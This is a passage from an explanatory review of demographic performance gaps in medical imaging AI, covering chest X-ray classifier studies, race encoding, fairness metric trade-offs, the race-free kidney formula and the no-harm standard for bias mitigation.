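The comparison also rests on few patients. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, which would be about 36 of the 666, and only images from sick patients count towards a miss rate. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which so few images cannot support. They most likely got these values by treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate evidence.

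Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on five collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For 31 of the 48 findings they examined in PadChest, the Spanish collection, the miss rates of men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. For 45 findings, the miss rates of patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points. One hospital's patients are unlikely to explain such consistent gaps. But young and old people have different diseases in every country, which could also contribute to the gaps. Yang and colleagues confirmed that disease rates differed between groups in MIMIC-CXR, but they did not adjust the gaps for this.

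### Comparing patients within one hospital

The broadest test so far suggests that the gap between racial groups comes from the threshold, and that the gap between age groups comes partly from the model. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine public image encoders with 13 findings. They gave each classifier a single threshold, set to find 80% of cases in the validation data, and compared racial groups separately within MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

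None of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. The false-positive rate (the rate of false alarms) differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the disease, respectively. Sensitivity did not differ significantly by race at either hospital, so the evidence of a racial gap is much stronger for false alarms than for missed disease.

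Still, groups with more missed cases tended to have fewer false alarms, as in the example with two groups. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median classifier found 50% of cases in Hispanic patients, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and 70% of cases in White patients, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Age explained only part of the racial gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same direction, the difference in false alarms remained significant in 88 classifiers. Training the encoder on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not narrow the gap. The median gap was 9.6 points with balanced data and 8.9 with the original mix. Even an untrained encoder with random weights gave a gap of 9.3 points.

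Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, though the difference may partly reflect how hard older patients' X-rays are to read. The difference in false alarms between insurance groups was significant in 116 classifiers, but in only 18 when the team compared patients of similar age. This casts some doubt on the 2021 finding about Medicaid, whose members are mostly under 60, although the new study did not include the "no finding" label.

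The result for race does not prove that the classifiers rank patients equally well in every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference in AUROC was 0.060, and a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues also did not test whether separate thresholds would close the gaps without harming anyone.

### What a test must control for

Researchers need to compare patients within the same hospital before attributing a gap to the model. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data across hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so the pooled racial gap reflected a difference between hospitals.

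The groups also need a similar mix of ages, diseases, severity and camera views, which rebalancing or reweighting can provide. Gupta and colleagues rebalanced their test images this way when they compared adapters. The report should still include the unadjusted results, because they reflect the patients the hospital treats.

Researchers can tell whether a gap comes from the threshold or from the model's ability by measuring sensitivity twice. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) measures it once with a separate threshold for each group, set to give each a false-positive rate of 5%, and once with a shared threshold. If the gap appears only with the shared threshold, the threshold is causing it. If it appears both times, the model is worse at recognising the disease in the group with lower sensitivity.

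Tests can easily underestimate how much groups differ by chance, because one patient may have dozens of X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients at random, so any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still showed a significant difference in false alarms 52% of the time. When they resampled whole patients instead, this fell to 5%, the rate a sound test should have.

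The test labels must come from something other than the reports used to train the model. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, in which five radiologists agreed on the labels for each of 3,000 test images. But VinDr-CXR does not record race. Of the five collections Yang and colleagues used, only CheXpert has test images with both expert labels and patients' race, and those 666 images are far too few to show how much of the racial gap comes from the labels.

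## Whether hiding group identity helps, and whether the gain lasts at another hospital

A chest X-ray model can treat racial groups differently without any record of race, because it can infer race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University. AUROCs for Asian, Black and White patients were between 0.97 and 0.99 on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from one of the other hospitals. Radiologists cannot identify race from an X-ray, and most had assumed that the image contains no sign of it.

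Gichoya and colleagues could not find what made race predictable. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses with 0.61 at most, and age, sex, diagnoses and build together with 0.65. When the team trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC fell sharply, to 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than one would infer from the 0.61, though balancing a dataset usually shrinks it, which also hurts performance.

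Degrading the images did not hide race either. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUROC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, but the networks still predicted race well.

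Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making an imaging model "colorblind" may be impossible, and that developers should test for racial bias and design models to equalise results. They also wrote that models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different outcomes for different races. Their experiments did not test this claim, because they trained these networks to predict race, not disease.

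### How staff take the X-ray

Part of the racial signal comes from how staff take the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the direction of the view, contributed strongly to the recognition of race. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. For patients who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. If one group has more bedside images, the view is a clue to race that has nothing to do with anatomy.

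Lotter then set a separate threshold for each view. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced the racial difference in underdiagnosis. A hospital can set thresholds by view without knowing any patient's race, which avoids the main drawback of separate thresholds for racial groups.

*RadDiff* (2026), which describes software that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words, goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. The evidence for this is limited. The comparison used only images of White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95% confidence, and the differences between the two groups may be more obvious in these images than in most. Describing the differences also does not show which of them the classifier relied on. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still predicted race well when all the training images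 came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between machines cannot be the whole explanation.

### Encoding a group and using it

The best-known shortcut in medical imaging is recognising which hospital an image came from. Suppose that 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 2% from another. A model trained on both can score well by recognising the hospital, perhaps from the contrast its machines produce, and raising or lowering its estimate of the chance of pneumonia accordingly. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and Covid-19 models that learned this shortcut. They look accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training data but are less accurate at a new one.

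Models can also use race, sex and age as shortcuts. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that an imbalance between groups in the training data could cause models to use race or sex as a shortcut when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

However, a model can encode a group without using it. It encodes the group if its internal features contain information about who belongs to it, and it uses the group only if that information changes the diagnosis. Suppose a model calculates two features from each X-ray: *c*, the cloudiness of the lungs from 0 to 1, and *g*, which is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. It could combine them in either of these ways:

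score that ignores the group = 100 × *c*

score that uses the group = 100 × *c* − 20 × *g*

Suppose one sick patient from each group has a cloudiness of 0.6, and the threshold is 50. The formula that ignores the group gives both patients a score of 60 and flags them both. The formula that uses the group gives the patient in group B only 40, so it misses that patient's illness.

Researchers measure encoding with a probe:

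1. They train a model to diagnose a disease, then freeze its weights.
2. They run X-rays through it and save the features from the layer just before the diagnosis.
3. They train a simple classifier to predict each patient's group from those features.
4. They measure the classifier's AUROC on new patients.

In the example, the probe's AUROC would be 1 whichever formula the model used, because *g* is among the features either way. A probe therefore cannot show whether a model uses group identity.

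A model trained for diagnosis may also encode race much less than one trained to predict it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic model on Boston X-rays, using only frontal views and one image per patient. Their probe for race reached only 0.64. They then tried to hide race further by changing the images before training. The table shows results on X-rays from Stanford.

| Change to the images | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Racial difference in disease AUROC |
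|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Adjusting local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blanking out everything but the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen favour cropping, which hid race slightly with almost no loss of accuracy. But the amount of racial information left in the images did not predict the size of the gap. Blanking hid race best but left the gap unchanged. Adjusting the contrast did not hide race, though it narrowed the gap a little. On the Boston images, none of the changes had much effect on the probe's results, and cropping slightly widened the gap.

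### A test with 3,456 models

A year before the CheXzero comparison, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest study of whether encoding leads to unequal results. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR:

4 diagnoses × 4 ways of grouping patients × 6 training methods × 12 settings × 3 random starts = 3,456

The diagnoses were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. The groupings were age, race, sex, and sex and race together. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with resampling, GroupDRO, two kinds of adversarial training, and averaging a model's weights over the course of training. For each model, they used a probe to measure how strongly it encoded group identity. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed.

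Ordinary models encoded all four groupings and had gaps in all of them. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. In a smaller test on eye photographs, the age gap in missed retinal disease was 43 points. On skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

Models that encoded group identity more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The table shows the correlation, *R*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

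| Diagnosis | Grouping | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but judging by their p-values, each rests on roughly 25 to 35 models rather than thousands. They also don't show that encoding caused the gaps. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and one setting could affect both encoding and the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode group identity without using that information.

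They also found that correction works on new patients from the same source. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But when predicting "no finding", models with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

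### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy carried over well, as the models with the highest AUROCs in Boston also tended to have the highest elsewhere. The team also compared the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps on the outside data, for each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and grouping, and found that fairness often did not carry over.

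For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap at other hospitals was 0.98, so a developer could have picked the fairest model from the Boston results alone. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 settings and positive but below 0.5 in three more, so in half the settings the Boston gap was a poor or misleading guide to the gap at another hospital.

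One reason is that a move to a new hospital can harm one group more than another. Yang and colleagues split the new gap into parts. For women and men, it is:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + rise in women's miss rate − rise in men's miss rate

They applied this to an ordinary "no finding" model that they had trained at Stanford and tested in Boston:

3.2 points = 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8

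At Stanford, the rates at which the model wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy were 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Closing the gap at Stanford would have made almost no difference to the gap in Boston.

### Choosing a model for an unfamiliar hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested how a developer should choose a model without data from the hospital that will use it. They discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, then compared eight ways of choosing among the rest, in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and grouping. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' group led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among training methods, one of the two kinds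 of adversarial training did best.

This advice is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, probably because the team counted resamples as separate evidence, as in the CheXzero comparison. Only two of the six collections record race, and one of them supplied the training data, so only eight of the 42 settings involve race, all using images from Stanford. The advice is therefore better supported for age and sex than for race.

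In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, says hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. Other hospitals can at least test a purchased model on each group of their patients before using it. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the FDA did not require testing on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring each group's results after adopting a model.

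### Why another study found the opposite

Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the largest gaps between groups when they used the encoder layers that revealed least about race. This seems to conflict with the advice to prefer models that encode less about group identity.

Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, using the same threshold for everyone, while Gupta and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC. Subtracting 20 points from everyone in group B, as in the example above, makes the model miss more illness in that group without changing the group's AUROC. A model could use race in this way and show no gap in Gupta and colleagues' test.

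The two studies also examined different groups. Two of the three strongest correlations in Yang and colleagues' study were for age, which Gupta and colleagues did not examine. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, so they may separate sick from healthy patients less reliably in some groups for reasons unrelated to how much they reveal about race.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) directly tested whether encoding group identity matters. They altered features from three fixed encoders so that a linear classifier could no longer recover sex, race or age, and then trained new diagnostic classifiers on them. One of the encoders was Rad-DINO, which Gupta and colleagues used. The alteration reduced the differences between age groups in how often the diagnostic classifiers declared sick patients healthy.

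That result supports Yang and colleagues on age and shows that hiding patients' group identity can help even when the encoder stays fixed. It does not establish the same for race. Askari and Golnari also fitted the erasure on all their patients, including those in the test set, because they meant it as an analysis, not a method for hospitals to use.

Removing group labels from the training text seems to do less. Lotfinia and colleagues trained image encoders on X-rays paired with reports. For some encoders they deleted demographic terms from the reports, and for others they added a sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age band. Across the encoders they trained, racial groups still differed in false alarms but not significantly in AUROC.

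Researchers could settle the matter by applying both teams' measures to the same models. At two hospitals, they would measure each group's AUROC, and its error rates at a shared threshold, before and after erasing race from the features. If erasing race narrowed the gap in error rates but left the AUROCs unchanged, both studies would be right. If neither changed, the correlations Yang and colleagues found for race would probably have some other cause.

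### When group information is medically useful

Hiding a patient's group also removes useful information if group membership helps predict the patient's risk. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer. A model that estimates breast cancer risk should use sex, but only as much as its real effect on the disease warrants.

Race is harder to justify as an input because it usually stands in for something else, such as poverty. Yang and colleagues point out that the links between race and these other factors may vary between places and over time. An adjustment for race that improves a model in Boston could therefore make it worse in another city, or in Boston 20 years later.

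Medicine has already tried removing race from written formulas, most clearly in those for kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle, in a patient's blood to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering. In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than others whose kidneys filtered equally well. The 2009 version of the widely used CKD-EPI formula therefore multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159.

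The adjustment affected who could get a transplant. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney once the estimate falls to 20. Take two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests:

estimate for a patient who is not Black = 18

estimate for a Black patient = 18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The Black patient would have to wait for the disease to get worse before joining the other patient in the queue.

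McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that a 2021 version of the formula dropped race, but that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In 2023, according to HCPLive (2026), the network that runs the US transplant system required every transplant centre to review its waiting list and submit corrected waiting times for Black candidates whom the old formulas had disadvantaged.

American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of the results. Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and their transplant rates rose. These benefits are large, but they come from restoring lost time, so they do not show how accurate the new formula is. According to the summary, the researchers also want to learn more about long-term effects and make sure that centres apply the corrections consistently.

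Critics usually object that a formula without race may be less precise. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes guidance on replacing such formulas, answers that individual care should rest on relevant, evidence-based factors, not broad racial categories. One such factor for kidneys is cystatin C, a blood protein that doctors can measure as well as creatinine and whose level depends less on muscle.

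Other formulas are changing too, as KFF reported in November 2026. The National Kidney Foundation, which campaigned for the 2021 change, says it also persuaded officials to remove race from an index that rates donated kidneys.

Race is harder to remove from an X-ray model than from the old kidney formula, where it was a single multiplier that anyone could see and delete. They could then check the effect by recalculating a patient's result. In the X-ray model's neural network, information about race may be spread across hundreds of features that also help with diagnosis.

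The kidney case also shows why hospitals should keep records of race even when they remove it from a formula. Transplant centres could restore the lost waiting time only because they could identify which patients were Black.

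## Whether closing a gap makes the model worse for someone

Restoring Black kidney patients' lost waiting time must have moved some other candidates down the list, because there are not enough donated kidneys for everyone. Diagnosing one patient correctly does not require misdiagnosing another, yet many methods for closing gaps have made diagnosis worse for some patients, and sometimes for all of them.

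### Why fairness standards conflict

Equalised odds requires sensitivity and the false-positive rate to be the same across groups. Doctors also care about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are ill, because they use it to judge how seriously to take a flag. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that an imperfect model cannot equalise all three measures when the condition is more common in one group.

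Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a criminal justice score that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had accused it of bias because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating meant about the same probability of reoffending (PPV) for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart, the error rates have to differ if PPV is equal.

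The proof takes three steps. Take *N* patients, of whom a share *p* are ill:

1. The model finds *N* × *p* × sensitivity of the ill patients.
2. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so each true case comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms.
3. There are *N* × (1 − *p*) healthy patients. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives the false-positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

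If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, so the false-positive rates must differ too. Suppose the disease rate is 30% in group A and 10% in group B, and the model has a sensitivity and a PPV of 80% in both. With 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Ill | Found | Flagged | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 240 | 300 | 60 of 700 | 8.6% |
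| Group B | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |

A developer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 8.6% and keep its sensitivity at 80%. Group B would have 77 false alarms instead of 20, and only 51% of its flagged patients would be ill. Or the developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 2.2% and keep its PPV at 80%, but the model would find only 62 of group A's 300 ill patients.

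The conflict disappears if the disease is equally common in both groups, the model never raises a false alarm, or the developer drops the requirement for equal false-positive rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal sensitivity and equal PPV are compatible, as they are in the table. This may be the best compromise for a disease that is dangerous to miss, though healthy people in group A get more false alarms.

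Equal PPV is close to equal calibration, though a calibrated model can still have unequal PPVs at a given threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether to give up calibration when it conflicts with other fairness standards. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that this is sometimes right when underlying rates differ between groups, but it doesn't conclude that equal error rates are the right standard. In medicine, giving up calibration is harmful because doctors use the predicted risk to decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

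Forcing one error rate to be equal across groups can also remove most of a model's predictive value. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes an exercise that made risk scores for Black defendants gradually less informative. Their false-positive rate matched that of white defendants only when the AUROC of their scores had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The people jailed because of those scores would have been selected mostly by chance, rather than because they were especially risky.

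### Equal errors through worse diagnosis

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reported a similar result. It compared nine alternatives to ordinary training on the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert datasets, for predicting pneumothorax, fractures and "no finding". The simplest balanced the groups by resampling, and another trained a separate model for each group. Four aimed for equal error rates across groups, and three, including GroupDRO, aimed to help whichever patients the model served worst.

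Three of the methods for equal error rates add a penalty to the training loss. The team increased the weight of this penalty step by step for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, and the gaps between ethnic groups in both error rates eventually closed. But no group's overall performance improved at any point. By the time the gaps had closed, AUROC had fallen sharply and calibration had worsened. Performance fell for the worse-served group too, which goes beyond ordinary levelling down.

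The other methods did less damage but brought little benefit. None of the nine beat simple balancing for the worst-served group on any measure. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training, mostly in AUROC.

This is good evidence against heavy penalties for unequal errors, which reward a smaller gap however the model achieves it. It does not show that closing a gap always makes a model much worse. Yang and colleagues later closed a gap in missed disease with little loss of AUROC, but they compared only one error rate, whereas these penalties try to equalise two. The labels were also poor. When a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding", the label was right for only 64%. It was least accurate for the oldest patients, for whom the models also performed worst. Equalising errors measured against labels like these may not equalise the models' actual errors.

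Zong and colleagues tested the same question more broadly in MEDFAIR, training over 7,000 models on ten medical collections, including skin photographs, eye images, CT scans and brain MRI. They ranked the methods on each collection by overall AUROC, the worst-served group's AUROC and the gap between groups. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures, whether the patients came from the same source as the training data or a different one.

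SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUROC, but its lead over ordinary training was not significant. It averages a model's weights over many training steps and ignores groups. Zong and colleagues note that such methods can help every group and still widen the gap if they help the better-served group more.

A simpler step did help. Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best average result. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions where switching to another could help one group only by hurting another, and kept the one with the highest AUROC for the worst-served group. This significantly improved that group's results without significantly lowering the overall AUROC. It requires group labels in the validation data but no new training method.

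The other methods may still be useful despite their results in MEDFAIR. Some of its collections are very small (the smallest has 110 scans), and the causes of bias differ between collections. A method that corrects one cause could work well where that cause is the main one and still have an unremarkable average rank.

### When one group is harder to diagnose

Some gaps remain even after ideal training. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a model's average squared error for a group into three parts:

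expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias here means the model's systematic error, and variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular sample of patients. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the input does not contain enough information. A shortage of training examples can increase bias and variance but not irreducible error.

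Suppose a model's error is 0.10 for men and 0.15 for women, and the irreducible error is 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. More data and better training could lower the women's error to 0.11 at best. To make the errors equal at 0.10, the hospital would need more informative images or tests for women. Without them, the only way to equalise the errors is to make the model worse for men.

Petersen and colleagues think this may apply to chest X-rays. In Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment, models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax. This may be because breast tissue obscures part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, and training on more X-rays of the same kind from women would not change that.

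But improving results for one group need not harm another. In an earlier study of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, members of the same team increased the share of women in the training data while keeping its total size fixed. Results improved slightly for both sexes, even though the model was trained on scans from fewer men. If the disease looks much the same in two groups but the scans are clearer in one, training on more of the clearer scans can improve results for both.

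### The objection to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to defining fairness as a smaller gap between groups. Suppose a cancer-screening model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 75% in group B, and a developer replaces it with one that finds 70% in both. The gap is gone, but both groups are worse off. For every 100 people with cancer in each group, the new model misses 20 more in group A and 5 more in group B.

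The argument is an old one in political philosophy, where Derek Parfit and others used it against the idea that equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but they argue that developers seldom do the analysis needed to justify it. They would set a minimum instead:

sensitivity in every group ≥ the chosen minimum

With a minimum of 85%, the screening model's developer would have to improve results for group B and would gain nothing by making them worse for group A. It would still be unclear who sets the minimum and what to do if no available model reaches it.

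Defenders of equal error rates reply that a gap can be unjust even when levelling down would not help. On this view, patients in group B have a complaint if the model works less well for them because the developer built and tested it mainly on group A. Someone can hold this view and still reject the model that finds 70% in both groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) similarly treats comparisons between groups as a check for structural injustice.

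The reply is persuasive, but it only supports treating a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate and perhaps to compensate the people it harms. It doesn't make equal error rates a good target for training, because a model can reach them without correcting whatever caused the injustice.

A stronger defence is that every sick patient deserves the same chance of a correct diagnosis. The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2022 that equal error rates express a principle of this kind. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, answer that the principle concerns individuals' chances, which equal group averages do not guarantee. For example, a model might find 80% of cancers of every type in group A, but all common cancers and only 60% of rare ones in group B. If half of group B's cancers are rare, the model's sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but a patient in group B with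 a rare cancer has a 60% chance of having it found, compared with 80% for any cancer patient in group A.

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) does not recommend correcting every gap. It does not count a gap as unfair if a biological difference makes prediction harder, though it asks developers to document it. The paper also suggests that correcting a gap may do more harm than good if the gap affects very few patients and the correction lowers overall accuracy. In that case, it proposes restricting the model's use for that group. This protects patients from a model that works poorly for them, but if developers restricted use routinely, the small groups that datasets already neglect would often go without the tool.

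### Testing the no-harm standard

The no-harm standard is an attempt to satisfy both sides. It allows a developer to reduce a gap only if no group ends up worse off than with ordinary training:

for every group *g*: error of the new model in *g* ≤ error of the ordinary model in *g*

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) built NH-Fair, a benchmark based on this rule. Only two of its seven image collections are medical: HAM10000, which they divided by age, and Fitz17k, a set of skin photographs they divided into lighter and darker skin. The others contain faces, people in everyday scenes, and birds.

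A badly tuned ordinary model is easy to beat, so Tan and colleagues tuned ordinary training separately for each dataset before comparing it with 13 alternatives. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), its learning rate and the model's starting weights made the most difference. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat the tuned model.

The table shows AUROCs for the two medical collections. The figures for the better-served group come from adding the reported gap to the worse-served group's AUROC.

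| Training method | HAM10000, worse-served | HAM10000, better-served | Fitz17k, worse-served | Fitz17k, better-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, well tuned | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Random augmentation | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Bias mimicking | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.923 |
| GroupDRO | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.920 |
| Penalty on the group gap | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.904 |

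On HAM10000, the penalty narrowed the gap by making results worse for both age groups. Bias mimicking, a way of resampling the training images, improved results for both groups and narrowed the gap in both collections, so closing a gap does not have to harm anyone. But it did not do both on any of the other five collections, and many of the differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

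Tan and colleagues recommend random augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. It raised overall accuracy or AUROC on all seven collections and never lowered the worst-served group's result. Whether it reduced disparities, as they also claim, depends on the measure. Error rates became more equal on four of the seven collections, including both medical ones, but the gap in accuracy or AUROC widened on five. On HAM10000, the whole gain in AUROC went to the better-served group.

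Developers also have to predict whether a method will be harmless for new patients. Last-layer retraining appeared to improve results for both groups on all seven image collections when Tan and colleagues measured it on the validation images they had used to choose its settings. On separate test images, it improved results for both groups on only two. Random augmentation did so on all seven with either set of images. A hospital that checks for harm on the same images the developer used to choose the model may therefore miss harm to new patients.

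### Whether larger models have smaller gaps

Tan and colleagues found little sign that bigger models work better for every group, which would have given developers a possible way to avoid the trade-off. Adding layers to an ordinary image classifier had weak or inconsistent effects on fairness. They also compared several sizes of general models that answer questions about images, none of them current. The table shows averages over the five non-medical collections.

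| Model family | Size (billions of weights) | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 68.2% → 70.8% | 3.9 → 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 77.4% → 78.4% | 2.9 → 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 67.3% → 75.8% | 10.5 → 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 74.5% → 76.0% | 10.1 → 11.1 points |

The largest version was more accurate than the smallest in every model family, but the gap shrank only in Gemma 3. Model family mattered more than size. The skin tests excluded these models because they gave no usable probabilities for calculating AUROC, and MEDFAIR used only one type of network, a small one. So there is little direct evidence on whether a very large model would have smaller gaps in medical imaging.

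A small gap may only reflect a model that performs poorly overall, as with GPT-5.2 on skin cancer. A version of CLIP altered to reduce bias had an AUROC gap of 0.022 on HAM10000, about half that of the ordinary classifier, but its overall AUROC was only 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5.

### What the no-harm standard leaves open

The no-harm standard rules out the screening model that finds 70% of cancers in both groups, a model hardly anyone would defend. It is less helpful when a change improves results for one group but worsens them for another. In the earlier example, it rules out a replacement model that finds ten more sick patients in group B but nine fewer in group A, even though the replacement is better by the max-min standard.

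The standard also allows gaps to grow, as on HAM10000, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks the gap itself is unjust. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining the two ideas by requiring equal results across groups without letting any group fall below its level under ordinary training. This rules out levelling down, but when one group is harder to diagnose, there may be no model that meets both conditions. Max-min standards can also do harm. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* warns that a rule requiring the worst-off members of each group to do equally well could make them worse off in every group.

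Lowering the threshold for group B catches illness in more of its sick patients but also causes more false alarms among its healthy ones. Whether the group is worse off therefore depends on how one weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

A rule against harming any group is hardest to defend when treatment is scarce. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes the losses that a fairness method causes needlessly from those that limited resources make unavoidable. If a clinic has 400 follow-up appointments and fills them all, it can offer more to group B only by offering fewer to group A. The rule would protect whichever group the existing model favours, even if that advantage comes from biased data. The kidney correction would have broken it, since some candidates lost places that they held only because the old formula had kept Black patients waiting.

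## Whether language models treat patients differently by identity

Emergency departments also ration care, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down. Some hospitals have begun testing language models to sort these patients, and researchers disagree about whether such models treat people differently by identity. A 2025 study of nine models found that a patient's income, housing and sexual orientation changed the models' advice. In November 2026, a study of 17 models found no reliable disadvantage by race or sex in how they treated pain.

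Both studies used identity-swap tests. A model passes if:

P(answer | case, identity A) = P(answer | case, identity B)

The test compares probabilities because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice.

### How text passes on an association

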